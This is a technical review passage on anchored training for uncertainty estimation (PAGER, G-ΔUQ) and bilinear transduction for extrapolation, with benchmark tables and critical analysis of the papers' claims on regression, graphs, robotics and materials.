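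The closest thing to a replication is *Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning on nuclear binding energy* (Huang, Wendt and colleagues, 2025), which used plain anchoring to predict how tightly a nucleus is bound from its numbers of protons and neutrons. This isn't an independent test either, because Huang, Wendt and colleagues work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where anchoring originated, and thank two of the method's inventors for discussions.

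They trained a small network on 2,789 nuclei, used every nucleus as a reference, and compared the network with an ensemble of 2,789 separately trained networks, far more than the usual five. Near the training data, the two methods gave similar uncertainties. Eight nuclei away, the ensemble's uncertainty was about three times the anchored network's, and much further out it was larger by orders of magnitude. When the training data came from a theoretical model, the true values lay within three standard deviations of the anchored prediction.

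Huang and colleagues conclude that the ensemble greatly overestimates the uncertainty and that anchoring is better at signalling when a prediction has become unreliable. The ensemble's wide spread came from networks they regard as poorly tuned, which fitted the training data well but extrapolated wildly. But epistemic uncertainty is supposed to include this disagreement between functions that fit the data, because the data can't determine which function is right. Their own training run also gives reason to doubt their conclusion, since saved versions of the anchored network with nearly the same validation loss made different predictions far from the data, and changing the reference in any one version can't capture that variation.

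## Anchored training for regression and graph networks

Most of the evidence for anchored training comes from image classifiers, but two later methods extend it to other problems. PAGER uses it to predict where a regression model will make large errors, and G-ΔUQ applies it to graph neural networks, where subtracting one input from another has no obvious meaning. Both papers test how widely anchoring applies, but they are not independent replications, because they share three authors, including two of the inventors of anchoring.

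### When a regression model is certain and wrong

A predicted number is nearly always slightly off, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, and how much error is acceptable depends on the use. *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple function to show that epistemic uncertainty, a common proxy for this error, can fail to reflect it. The function is $x^2$ except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it is $x^2 - 20$, and the training data have no points between about 2.2 and 2.7. In that gap, the anchored network's predictions hardly change with the reference but are far from the true curve. A network that continued the parabola to 2.5 would predict 6.25 with every reference, while the true value is −13.75.

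PAGER therefore adds a second score, which swaps the roles of the input and the reference. Normally the network receives $(r,\, x-r)$ and predicts the target of the test input $x$. For the second score it receives $(x,\, r-x)$, and should predict the target $y_r$ of the training sample $r$, which is known. The score is the largest error over the training samples, or over about 100 of them in practice:

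$$\text{Score}_1(x) = \max_{r}\,\bigl|\,y_r - F(x,\, r-x)\,\bigr|$$

In the earlier example, the network doubles numbers between 0 and 10. For the test input 5 and the training sample 2, it receives (5, −3) and should output 4, so an output of 4.1 has an error of 0.1. For the test input 30 and the same training sample, it receives (30, −28), and both numbers are far outside the ranges seen in training. If it outputs 19 instead of 4, the error is 15.

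Thiagarajan and colleagues present this score as a measure of how well an input and its target fit the training data, but it does not use the test input's true target, which is unknown. The training data, the network and the score would be the same if the function had no drop in the gap. The score can therefore show that inputs in the gap are unlike the training data, but not that the function changes there.

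Far from the training data, the swapped predictions can all be bad, so this score separates moderate from extreme cases poorly. A slower version measures how far the input has to move before the network works again:

$$\text{Score}_2(x) = \max_{r}\,\Bigl\|\,x - \arg\min_{\bar x}\bigl(|y_r - F(\bar x,\, r-\bar x)| + \lambda R(\bar x)\bigr)\Bigr\|_2$$

The penalty $R$ keeps the moved input $\bar x$ realistic. It comes from an anchored autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. On 1,000 inputs from one-dimensional problems, the fast score took 1.55 seconds and the slow one took 40.9 seconds.

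### Sorting inputs into risk groups

PAGER ranks the test inputs by uncertainty and by the second score, and cuts each ranking into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter. A second score in the highest quarter moves an input up one risk group:

| Uncertainty | Second score in the lower three quarters | Second score in the highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | In-distribution | Low risk |
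| Middle half | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| Highest quarter | Moderate risk | High risk |

Suppose a model predicts braking distances, the uncertainty cutoffs are 1 and 4 metres, and the top quarter of second scores starts at 10 metres. An input of 50 km/h with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres and a second score of 3 metres is in-distribution. An input of 95 km/h with an uncertainty of 2 metres and a second score of 12 metres is moderate risk, although its uncertainty alone would have made it low risk. An input of 160 km/h with an uncertainty of 9 metres and a second score of 40 metres is high risk.

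Like the rescaled uncertainties in Δ-UQ, these cutoffs depend on the test set. A quarter of the inputs always count as "low" uncertainty and fall into the two safest groups, even if every input lies far outside the training range. Cutoffs computed from ordinary held-out data would solve this.

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested PAGER on nine regression datasets with between 2 and 32,000 input variables, including simulated robot arms, house prices and interactions between drugs and proteins. They withheld training examples either from the middle of the target range (the 30th to 60th percentiles) or from the top (above the 70th). The baselines were DEUP, the error predictor from the earlier random-forest tests, and DataSUITE, which flags inputs whose features fit the training data poorly. A missed failure is an input in the two safest groups whose error is among the largest 20%, and a false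 alarm is an input in the two riskiest groups whose error is among the smallest 20%. Random sorting would give 20% for both. The averages over the nine datasets are:

| Method | Missed failures: middle withheld | Missed failures: top withheld | False alarms: middle withheld | False alarms: top withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEUP | 12.1% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| DataSUITE | 16.4% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
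| PAGER, fast score | 6.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| PAGER, slow score | 6.6% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 5.1% |

PAGER roughly halved both kinds of mistake. The slow score did no better overall here, but it usually separated neighbouring risk groups more cleanly and made fewer mistakes on blurred or frosted images.

The benefit of adding the fast score to the anchored uncertainty varied a lot. On one of four one-dimensional functions, it cut missed failures from 11.8% to 2.4%. On the function with the sudden drop, it cut them only from 5.95% to 5.61%, as one would expect, since the score can't detect the drop.

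DEUP also does much better with extra labelled data for calibration. In a task of predicting how far CIFAR-10 images had been rotated, this data lowered DEUP's missed failures from 14.9% to 4.6%, close to the 3.3% that PAGER achieved without it. PAGER's main advantage on that task is therefore that it doesn't need the data. The comparison doesn't include a deep ensemble, so it doesn't show whether anchoring is the best choice for PAGER's uncertainty component.

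### Where to subtract in a graph

A graph neural network takes in nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, with a feature vector for each node. Each message-passing layer updates every node's vector using its neighbours' vectors. A readout step then pools the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph, and a classifier turns that into a prediction.

Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, explain why the usual subtraction fails on graphs. A molecule with 20 atoms and one with 61 have no matching entries to subtract. Even when two graphs are the same size, subtracting a link (1) from a missing link (0) gives a link of strength −1, which is meaningless. Their method, G-ΔUQ, leaves the links unchanged and applies the references in one of three places.

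The first option is to anchor the node features. G-ΔUQ fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of all training nodes and draws references from it, which works for graphs of any size. During training, each node gets its own reference. Message passing then mixes these references, so after three layers a node's vector depends on the references of every node within three links. Trivedi and colleagues chose a Gaussian partly because it keeps this mixture simple enough to learn.

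Their formula for this option pairs the residual with the original features, but their pseudocode pairs it with the reference. The difference matters because a model that receives the original features can ignore the reference, as Anirudh and Thiagarajan found earlier.

References can also be introduced at a hidden layer. The early layers run as usual, and the code shuffles the resulting node vectors across the batch to supply the references. Readout anchoring takes place after each graph has been pooled into a single vector $g$. The classifier then receives $(g_c,\, g-g_c)$, where $g_c$ is the pooled vector of another graph. This avoids the size problem because all pooled vectors have the same length.

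Both of these options make the network only partly stochastic, since the layers before the subtraction give the same output whatever the reference. An ensemble still needs its members to disagree. A reference taken from a deep layer carries information about the graph's structure, so Trivedi and colleagues expect changing it to produce more meaningful disagreement than adding noise to single nodes. They also point to earlier work on Bayesian neural networks, in which randomness in some layers worked as well as randomness in all of them and required less computation.

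### Larger graphs than in training

Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in the first version of the same paper, trained networks on the smaller half of the graphs in four datasets and tested them on the largest tenth. For a graph convolutional network, a standard message-passing design, the ECE over ten runs was:

| Dataset | No anchoring | First layer | Second layer | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
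| D&D | 0.209 | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.095 |
| NCI1 | 0.163 | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.108 |
| NCI109 | 0.224 | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.191 |
| PROTEINS | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.131 | 0.134 |

Readout anchoring improved calibration on all four datasets, but with a different network it did slightly worse than no anchoring on NCI109. The D&D dataset has the largest shift, from an average of 144 nodes per graph in training to 746 in testing. Anchoring at the first layer had an accuracy of only 9.3% on this two-class dataset, where always choosing the rarer class would have scored 20%. The 2024 version leaves D&D out of this experiment and describes a poor choice of layer as generally not very harmful.

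The split also changes the class balance. On D&D, one class makes up 35% of the training graphs and 80% of the test graphs, so the split doesn't test the effect of size alone. Readout anchoring's accuracy of 79.5% is no better than always predicting that class.

### Comparison with deep ensembles

The 2023 version also compares G-ΔUQ with deep ensembles on datasets with two kinds of shift. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. In a covariate shift, only the inputs change. The datasets contain graphs made from coloured digits, synthetic graphs and sentences. The last column gives results for an ordinary network that Trivedi and colleagues froze before training a new anchored classifier on top. The ECE on shifted data was:

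| What changes | Ordinary | Deep ensemble | Fully trained G-ΔUQ | Frozen network, anchored classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit colour, concept | 0.439 | 0.437 | 0.334 | 0.387 |
| Digit colour, covariate | 0.551 | 0.495 | 0.423 | 0.495 |
| Base graph, concept | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| Base graph, covariate | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.342 | 0.381 |
| Graph size, concept | 0.340 | 0.338 | 0.310 | 0.294 |
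| Graph size, covariate | 0.353 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.257 |
| Sentence length, concept | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.267 | 0.268 |
| Sentence length, covariate | 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.135 | 0.177 |

Fully trained G-ΔUQ beat the ensemble in seven of eight cases, but this lead is fragile. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the standard deviations for graph size under covariate shift are 0.2 or more. Three of the seven wins (both sentence shifts and the digit covariate shift) became ties in the 2024 version, which revised the figures. The anchored networks also trained for 50 extra epochs.

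Detecting the shifted graphs by their low confidence worked less well. The frozen variant had a higher AUROC than the ensemble in four of the eight cases and a lower one in the other four. Its best result was on graph size under covariate shift, at 0.830 against the ensemble's 0.715. On the sentence data, every method had an AUROC below 0.5, so the networks were more confident on the shifted sentences than on familiar ones.

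Trivedi and colleagues also used a network's confidence to estimate its accuracy on unlabeled, shifted data. The frozen variant's estimate was closer to the true accuracy than the ensemble's in five of the eight cases. But on the digits under covariate shift it was off by 39 percentage points, which is too inaccurate for deciding whether a model is fit for use.

Anchoring and ensembling can also work together. After training on upright digits, Trivedi and colleagues tested a message-passing network on digits rotated by 40°:

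| Method | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.245 | 67.9% |
| Anchored network | 0.162 | 63.6% |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.185 | 73.1% |
| Ensemble of anchored networks | 0.114 | 66.2% |

The paper describes anchored ensembles as better in both accuracy and calibration, but here they were seven points less accurate than ordinary ensembles. A user would have to decide whether the better calibration is worth the lost accuracy.

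### Anchoring only the last layer

Most users cannot retrain a large model from scratch to add anchoring, so the frozen variant matters most in practice. It also adds little inference time. On the digit graphs, anchoring at the first layer with ten references raised inference time from 25.8 to 181.5 seconds, because the whole network has to run ten times. An anchored classifier on a frozen network took 27.8 seconds with ten references, less than half the time of a three-network ensemble. Training took 8.6 seconds per epoch instead of 18.5.

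However, in the benchmark tests on shifted graphs, the anchored classifier appears to be a single linear layer. The pseudocode shows one, and the parameter counts agree, since readout anchoring adds exactly 300 weights per output. With weights $W_1$ for the reference and $W_2$ for the residual, the logits are

$$W_1 g_c + W_2(g - g_c) = W_2\, g + (W_1 - W_2)\, g_c$$

Changing the reference therefore adds the same amount to the logits of every graph. These tests use a fixed set of ten references, so the standard deviation of the logits is the same for every graph, however unfamiliar. G-ΔUQ scales the logits by this standard deviation, as Δ-UQ does, so the correction amounts to a fixed temperature for each class. Any improvement must come from this rescaling or from the retraining, not from predictions that vary more across references on unfamiliar graphs.

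The results after post-hoc calibration fit this explanation. On the digits under concept shift, G-ΔUQ had an ECE of 0.334 and the ordinary network had 0.439. After isotonic regression, a correction fitted on held-out data, their ECEs were 0.283 and 0.285. In other cases a difference remained, but G-ΔUQ did not always have the lower ECE.

Adding a hidden layer to the classifier would let the disagreement depend on the input, with little extra computation. Thiagarajan and colleagues tried an anchored regression head on a frozen network in the image-rotation task, and PAGER worked about as well as it did with a fully anchored network. But the frozen network had been trained on the same dataset, and the graph networks have only one or two million weights, so neither test shows how this would work with a large pretrained model. No head can help if the frozen layers map an unfamiliar input to the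 same features as a familiar one.

### How architecture-agnostic is anchoring?

The basic anchoring method carries over. For ordinary vectors and images, it needs only a wider first layer, and PAGER's anchored networks predicted slightly better than standard ones on image regression.

Even that small change can nearly double a model's size. On Cora, a network of scientific papers with about 8,700 features per paper, widening the first layer increased the number of weights from 2.8 million to 5.4 million. Anchoring improved calibration there, lowering ECE under one concept shift from 0.307 to 0.130. But a post-hoc correction with splines lowered ECE to 0.080 for the ordinary network and 0.068 for the anchored one.

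Anchored training on graphs also requires choosing where the references come from and at which layer they enter, and the results on D&D show that this choice can turn out very badly. Trivedi and colleagues have no automatic way to make it, and they acknowledge the risk of choosing without shifted validation data. Such data is often missing in the situations where a user would want a reliable uncertainty estimate.

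## Bilinear transduction: predicting outside the training range

An uncertainty estimate can indicate that an input lies outside the training range, but it doesn't supply the right answer. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced bilinear transduction, which is meant to predict correctly on such inputs. Like anchored training, it splits each input into a reference and a residual, but it processes the two in separate networks and combines the outputs only at the end, in an inner product. Under certain conditions, this gives correct predictions well outside the training range.

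### A new pair made of familiar parts

If the training inputs lie between 0 and 10, a test input of 15 is out of support. Bilinear transduction can represent it as a reference of 8 plus a residual of 7. The reference is an ordinary training input, and a residual of 7 occurs in training whenever the reference is between 0 and 3, so only the combination is new. Netanyahu and colleagues call this an out-of-combination problem, and *Compositional Conservatism* (2024), which applies the method to reinforcement learning, treats it as a special case of compositional generalisation.

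Training pairs every input with every other training input as its reference and minimises

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \neq i} \ell\bigl(\hat h(x_i - x_j,\; x_j),\; y_i\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is a loss such as the squared error. The pairs and targets are the same as in anchored training, but the predictor has a different form. For a residual $d$ and a reference $r$, it is

$$\hat h(d, r) = \langle f(d),\, g(r)\rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{p} f_k(d)\, g_k(r)$$

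Here $f$ and $g$ are separate networks that each turn their input into an embedding of $p$ numbers. If the output has several components, such as the three coordinates of a point, each component gets its own pair of embeddings.

At test time, a reference is eligible only if it leaves a residual within a small distance $\rho$ of some residual from training. The method picks one eligible reference at random. For the input 15, any training input between 5 and 10 will do. A reference of 3 won't, because it leaves a residual of 12, and no two training inputs are that far apart. Neither $f$ nor $g$ therefore has to extrapolate. (Searching for suitable references did nothing for anchored networks on corrupted images.)

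A sine wave shows why this can work. The addition formula

$$\sin(d + r) = \sin d \cos r + \cos d \sin r$$

is an inner product of two-part embeddings, $f(d) = (\sin d, \cos d)$ and $g(r) = (\cos r, \sin r)$. For the input 15, $f(7)$ is about (0.657, 0.754) and $g(8)$ about (−0.146, 0.989). Their inner product is 0.650, which is the sine of 15. If the two networks have learned these embeddings on the familiar range, the prediction is right even though no training input was larger than 10.

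The function doesn't have to repeat exactly. For example, $x \sin x$ grows with every period, and it has a decomposition into four parts.

### Three assumptions and a very loose guarantee

Netanyahu and colleagues prove that the method works under three assumptions. The coverage assumption concerns which pairs occur in training. For the input 15, the relevant pairs form four blocks:

| | References 0 to 3 | Reference 8 |
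|---|---|---|
| Residuals 0 to 2 | Inputs 0 to 5: seen | Inputs 8 to 10: seen |
| Residual 7 | Inputs 7 to 10: seen | Input 15: not seen |

The training pairs must cover three of the blocks, and the test pairs may come from the fourth. The low-rank assumption is that the true function is an inner product of embeddings with $p$ components, as the sine is with $p = 2$. All $p$ components must also vary enough in the top-left block to be distinguished using the data there.

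With one-part embeddings, each value is a product of two numbers, so the three blocks determine the fourth. If the values in the top row are 2 and 4 and the bottom-left value is 3, the missing value must be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. Filling in a table this way is called matrix completion, and the proof extends it to embeddings with more parts and to continuous inputs.

The resulting bound on the test error is

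$$R_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \kappa^2\left(1 + 64\,\frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\right) R_{\text{train}}$$

$R_{\text{train}}$ and $R_{\text{test}}$ are the mean squared errors over the training and test distributions. The density ratio $\kappa$ is larger when some of the required pairs are rare in training. $M$ is the largest absolute value of the target, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the weakest part of the true embeddings varies in the top-left block. The bound holds only if $R_{\text{train}}$ is at most $\sigma^2/4\kappa$.

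With $\kappa = 2$, $M = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the test error may be up to 4 × 257 = 1,028 times the training error. But $\kappa$ must be at least 3, because the definition requires $\kappa$ times the training distribution to cover three full probability distributions at once. This raises the factor to at least 9 × 257 = 2,313. Always predicting 0 on a sine gives a mean squared error of 0.5, so the training error would have to be below about 0.0002 to guarantee anything better.

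The printed formula also seems to contain an error, because its factor changes with the units of the target. Doubling every label multiplies $M^4$ by 16 but $\sigma^4$ only by 4. A more general theorem in the paper's appendix doesn't have this problem, and for a sine observed over whole periods it happens to give the same 257.

This is a worst-case bound, so actual errors may be far smaller. It is mainly useful for showing which quantities matter. The bound concerns unfamiliar inputs, and *Known Unknowns* (2025), which applies the method to materials and molecules, notes that the bound may not fully apply when the output is out of range.

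### One data width, and not much further

Netanyahu and colleagues first tried the method on functions of one variable. They trained on inputs from 20 to 40 and tested on 10 to 20 and 40 to 50. An ordinary network fitted the training points but failed outside that range, even with a first layer of sine features. Bilinear transduction accurately continued a mixture of periodic functions and a sawtooth. It also continued a pattern that grows with every repetition, where a network with built-in translation equivariance failed. It did much worse on a polynomial. The paper shows these results only as plots, without error figures, but the differences are large enough to see.

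Bilinear transduction could extrapolate beyond the training range by about the width of that range in each direction. Two training inputs between 20 and 40 differ by at most 20, so the largest input whose residual was seen in training is 40 + 20 = 60, and the smallest is 20 − 20 = 0. Inputs outside those limits have no eligible reference.

In *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) tried to extrapolate further by taking several steps. They worked in a related setting, where the unfamiliar object is a whole function rather than a single input. Their network receives a few examples of the new function, the outputs of a familiar reference function and the shift in parameters between the two. To predict a trajectory under a gravity of 25, for instance, it could start from one under a gravity of 20 and apply a shift of 5. For distant functions, they split the shift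 into familiar steps and use each result as the next reference.

On a family of quadratic functions, the mean squared errors were:

| Distance from the training range | Ordinary model | Relational model |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 120,000 | 733 |
| Three steps | 452,000 | 163,000 |
| Four steps | 1,090,000 | 494,000 |

The relational model's error is about 160 times smaller than the ordinary model's after one step, but only about two times smaller after four steps.

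### Why did the polynomial fail?

Netanyahu and colleagues explain that periodic functions have symmetries, which give them a low-rank structure once each input becomes a pair. But polynomials have that structure too. The simplest curved one splits exactly into three parts:

$$(d + r)^2 = d^2 \cdot 1 + 2d \cdot r + 1 \cdot r^2$$

The embeddings are $(d^2, 2d, 1)$ and $(1, r, r^2)$. A polynomial of degree $n$ needs at most $n + 1$ parts, so nine are enough for the degree-8 polynomial in the experiment. This is fewer than the 32 parts the same researchers used for grasping and robot control.

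The sawtooth has no exact finite decomposition, because it is an infinite sum of sine waves and each wave needs two parts. It is still very nearly low-rank. The version tested rises and falls evenly, and a single sine wave captures over 98% of the variance of such a function. So rank can't explain why the method succeeded on the sawtooth and failed on the polynomial.

A better explanation is conditioning, meaning how much a small error in the training range grows outside it. The polynomial experiment trained on inputs from −1 to 1 and tested as far as 1.6. The degree-8 Chebyshev polynomial stays between −1 and 1 on the training range but reaches about 2,170 at 1.6. Adding a thousandth of it to the true function changes the training values by at most 0.001, but it changes the value at 1.6 by about 2.2, where the true value is only 2.6. Even a model restricted to polynomials of degree 8 would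 need an extremely accurate fit to extrapolate that far.

For a sine wave of known frequency, a fit accurate to 0.001 over one full period is accurate to 0.001 everywhere. For quadratics, an error of 0.001 between −1 and 1 can grow to at most about 0.004 at 1.6. By this reasoning, $x^2$ should be one of the easy cases. Netanyahu and colleagues tested only the degree-8 polynomial, but a run on $x^2$ with three-part embeddings would test this with little compute.

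The problem isn't specific to neural networks. In *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, Hay and Sharon (2026) measure the same growth with an extrapolation condition number and stress that a close fit inside the sampled range guarantees little outside it. Their remedy requires a known function that stays within a certain distance of the true one outside that range.

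### Low rank is not enough

The one-part example shows how conditioning affects matrix completion. The missing value was 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, and if the model learns 2.01 instead of 2, it predicts 5.97. If the three known values are instead 0.02 (top left), 0.2 (top right) and 0.1 (bottom left), the missing value is 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.02 = 1. The same error of 0.01 then changes 0.02 to 0.03 and lowers the prediction to 0.67.

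A similar problem arises near the edge of the method's range. For the input 15, the familiar block in the table combined references from 0 to 3 with residuals from 0 to 2. For the input 19, with a reference of 9.5 and a residual of 9.5, the block shrinks to references and residuals between 0 and 0.5. A sine is almost a straight line over such a short stretch, so its two parts are hard to tell apart. The weaker part varies by 0.5 over a full period and by 0.27 for residuals from 0 to 2, but by only 0.02 for residuals from 0 to 0.5. The guarantee therefore weakens well before the outer limit of one data width.

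Coverage can also fail in a way that better training accuracy cannot fix. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, 2023) gives an example in which the true value is 1 in the three familiar blocks and higher in the fourth. The extra amount comes from a feature that is absent from the top-left block and shows up only when both parts of the pair are of the new kind. A model that always predicts 1 has zero training error but is wrong on every unseen pair.

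In another of the paper's examples, extrapolation fails because the model's embeddings have more dimensions than they need. The true value is 1 everywhere, so one dimension would be enough, but the model uses two. For both members of a pair, it learns the embedding (1, 0) for values in the top-left block and (1, 1) for all others. Every training pair includes at least one (1, 0), so the inner product is 1 and the training error is zero. In an unseen pair, both embeddings are (1, 1), so the model predicts 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 instead of 1.

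This makes the theorem hard to apply to bilinear transduction in practice. A sine needs only two parts, and for a model with 32 the theorem's $\sigma^2$ is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee. If such a model still extrapolates well, something else must keep training away from these bad solutions, perhaps gradient descent's tendency to find simple ones. Simchowitz and colleagues propose a more careful procedure that first trains wide embeddings, then estimates which of their directions carry a real signal in the top-left block, discards the others and trains a narrower model to match. They prove that this can bring the test error close to zero even when the importance of successive parts declines gradually, as it does in most real data.

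### Grasping and robot control

The larger experiments used simulated robots. In the grasping task, the model predicted where to grip a mug, bottle or teapot from a cloud of points on its surface. Subtracting one point cloud from another makes little sense, so Netanyahu and colleagues summarised each cloud in 12 numbers that give its centre and three principal directions. The test objects were rotated, shifted and enlarged beyond the range seen in training.

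In the control tasks, the model imitates expert demonstrations. For pushing, all 1,000 demonstrations moved an object to a goal on one side of the table, and the test goals lay on the other side. The method picks a demonstration whose goal differs from the new goal by an amount seen in training, and uses that demonstration's state at each time step as the reference. In the slider task, a brush must strike a ball so that it rolls to a target. The ball's mass was between 60 and 130 in training and between 5 and 15 in the test. In another task, a robot hand with many joints carries a ball to a new place. In all the control tasks, the test values lie no farther from the training range than the width of that range.

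The table gives the average errors outside the training range. "Pairs only" means an ordinary network that receives the reference and the residual together and does not use the inner product.

| Task | Linear model | Plain network | Pairs only | Bilinear transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping, all objects | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| Reaching | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Pushing | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
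| Slider | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Robot hand | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

In the pushing task, bilinear transduction had an error of 0.02, close to the expert's 0.012, while the plain network had an error of 0.258 and the pairs-only version 0.159. But in the robot hand task, bilinear transduction's error was about four times the expert's 0.035.

Some of the tasks were easy enough for a linear model, which reached new goals as well as bilinear transduction did. It also did about as well when the objects in the grasping task were only rotated or only resized, and it did better on rotated mugs (an error of 0.005 against 0.010). So the plain network does badly partly because it is too flexible, and a simpler model would sometimes fix that without a drawback.

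The grasping results also depended on category labels. During training, the model saw only pairs of objects from the same category, such as two mugs, because the relation between a mug and a teapot is much more complicated. Without the labels, the error in a separate test rose from 0.027 to 0.068. A second network, trained on 600 labelled examples to choose the pairs, reduced the error to 0.024.

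### The inner product does most of the work

Bilinear transduction changes the training protocol by presenting inputs as pairs, and the model by adding the inner product. The pairs-only network makes only the first change, so the two effects can be measured separately. In the pushing task, pairs account for about two fifths of the improvement over the plain network and the inner product for the rest. But these shares are based on errors averaged over six network sizes with one training run each, and the errors vary a lot. With a fixed size and three random seeds, the errors were 0.355 for the plain network, 0.337 for pairs only and 0.022 for bilinear transduction, so pairs account for only about a twentieth of the improvement.

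Results on the other tasks were mostly similar. Using pairs alone barely helped in grasping and increased the error in the slider and robot-hand tasks. The protocol on its own is therefore a poor way to extrapolate.

But the inner product also needs the pairs. Netanyahu and colleagues built a function of two variables from a tile of random values that repeats with changes of sign. A model that took the inner product of the two raw coordinates' embeddings failed to continue the pattern, because the function isn't low-rank in those coordinates. It becomes low-rank only when the model compares points in different tiles, and even then the model had to learn which points to compare. This is only one artificial function, but the result fits well with the theory that comparing pairs exposes structure the inner product can use to extrapolate.

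Bilinear transduction doesn't always perform best. With an extra layer of sine features at the input, its error in the slider task was 0.256, compared with 0.134 for pairs only and 0.151 for the plain network. It was also slightly worse than pairs only with the robot hand, but it remained clearly better in pushing and grasping.

Structures other than an inner product may also work. Ousherovitch and Wang used ordinary fully connected networks. These networks also receive the reference function's outputs, so they only have to learn how to change a known answer, whereas bilinear transduction has to produce the whole answer from the pair.

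Bilinear transduction restricts the architecture more than anchored training does. The two embeddings can come from almost any kind of network, but the last step must be an inner product, and the inputs must be represented in a way that makes subtracting them meaningful.

### Is an unseen pair a warning or an opportunity?

When a combination of reference and residual is unfamiliar, anchored training should give different predictions for different references, which signals uncertainty, but in bilinear transduction every eligible reference should still lead to the same, correct answer.

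If the training inputs lie between 0 and 10 and the test input is 30, every residual (the test input minus a training reference) is at least 20, larger than any seen in training. Bilinear transduction then has no basis for a prediction, and the model can at best warn that the input is out of range. Between 10 and 20, both the reference and the residual can be familiar, so the model could either predict or warn.

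If the function is close to low-rank, training covers the three blocks, and the problem is well conditioned, then the data can determine the answer outside the training range. In that case, a model that has found the right embeddings will give the same prediction with every reference, and its low uncertainty is justified. An ordinary network trained on pairs, as in anchored training, is not constrained to a bilinear form, so its predictions are more likely to vary with the reference.

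Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If $\hat y_k$ is the prediction with reference $k$, $\mu$ the mean of the $K$ predictions and $y$ the true value, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_k - y)^2 \;=\; (\mu - y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_k - \mu)^2$$

For instance, the network that learned to double numbers predicted 52, 61 and 70 for the input 30, where the true value is 60. The average squared error is 55, of which 54 comes from disagreement among the predictions and 1 from the error of their mean. Large disagreement therefore proves that single-reference predictions are inaccurate, but small disagreement doesn't prove that they are accurate, because it leaves out any error that all the predictions share. In the example by Simchowitz and colleagues, the model that always predicts 1 would have zero disagreement, yet it is wrong on every unseen pair.

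One could test this on the existing models. Bilinear transduction usually has many eligible references but uses only one, and Netanyahu and colleagues don't report how much the prediction changes with the choice of reference. If predictions from different references agreed on the sawtooth and disagreed on the polynomial, the same model could extrapolate where the structure allows it and give a warning where it doesn't. If they also agreed on the polynomial, agreement would be no reason to trust a prediction outside the training range.

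## Bilinear transduction applied to materials, molecules and offline reinforcement learning

Netanyahu and colleagues designed bilinear transduction for inputs outside the training range. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues apply it to materials whose property values are higher than any in the training data. In a database search for an exceptionally stiff material, for example, the candidates may contain only familiar elements, but the best of them are stiffer than any material in the training data. *Compositional Conservatism* applies the method to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from recorded data alone and can end up in states that the recordings don't cover.

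### New values from familiar inputs

A model may have to predict values outside its training range even when the inputs lie within the range of its training inputs. Suppose an alloy of two metals is hardest when it contains equal amounts of each. If the hardest 5% of samples are removed from the training set, their compositions lie between those of the remaining alloys. But a model that never predicts beyond its training values will underestimate the hardness of every removed sample. If hardness instead rose steadily with the share of one metal, the same split would also remove one end of the input range.

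For each property, Segal and colleagues hold out the 5% of samples with the highest values. They use a random 5% of the rest for validation and train on what remains. The tests cover twelve properties of solids, from three databases, and four properties of molecules. The input for each solid is a list of numbers computed from its chemical formula, so it doesn't include how the atoms are arranged.

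The method chooses references by analogy. For a new material, it picks the training material whose difference from it most closely matches a difference between two training materials. For the held-out material B₄ReU, a boride of rhenium and uranium with a high bulk modulus (resistance to compression), it picked BiHoPd, a compound of bismuth, holmium and palladium. The two share no elements, but the step from BiHoPd to B₄ReU closely resembles a step in the training data, from BiDyPd to B₄ReTh. BiHoPd and BiDyPd differ only in having holmium or dysprosium, which are neighbours in the periodic table, and B₄ReU and B₄ReTh differ only in having uranium or thorium, which are two places apart.

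The combination in this example is less new than it seems, because the reference and the residual both nearly match those of a single training pair. A nearest-neighbour method could also have started from the thorium boride, but it could only have returned a value from the training data, and the uranium boride's value is higher than all of those.

### Lower errors, but few extreme values detected

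Bilinear transduction had the lowest average error on ten of the twelve solid properties and on all four molecular ones. The baselines for solids were ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) and two neural networks, MODNet and CrabNet. In this selection of results, the best baseline can differ between the error and the precision:

| Property and database | Samples | Error: best baseline | Error: bilinear | Precision: best baseline | Precision: bilinear |
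|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus, Materials Project | 6,307 | 57.8 GPa | 45.8 GPa | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Shear modulus, Materials Project | 6,184 | 65.3 GPa | 63.2 GPa | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Elastic anisotropy, Materials Project | 6,331 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Band gap, AFLOW | 14,123 | 1.47 eV | 1.51 eV | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Yield strength, Matbench | 312 | 731 MPa | 591 MPa | 0.00 | 0.67 |
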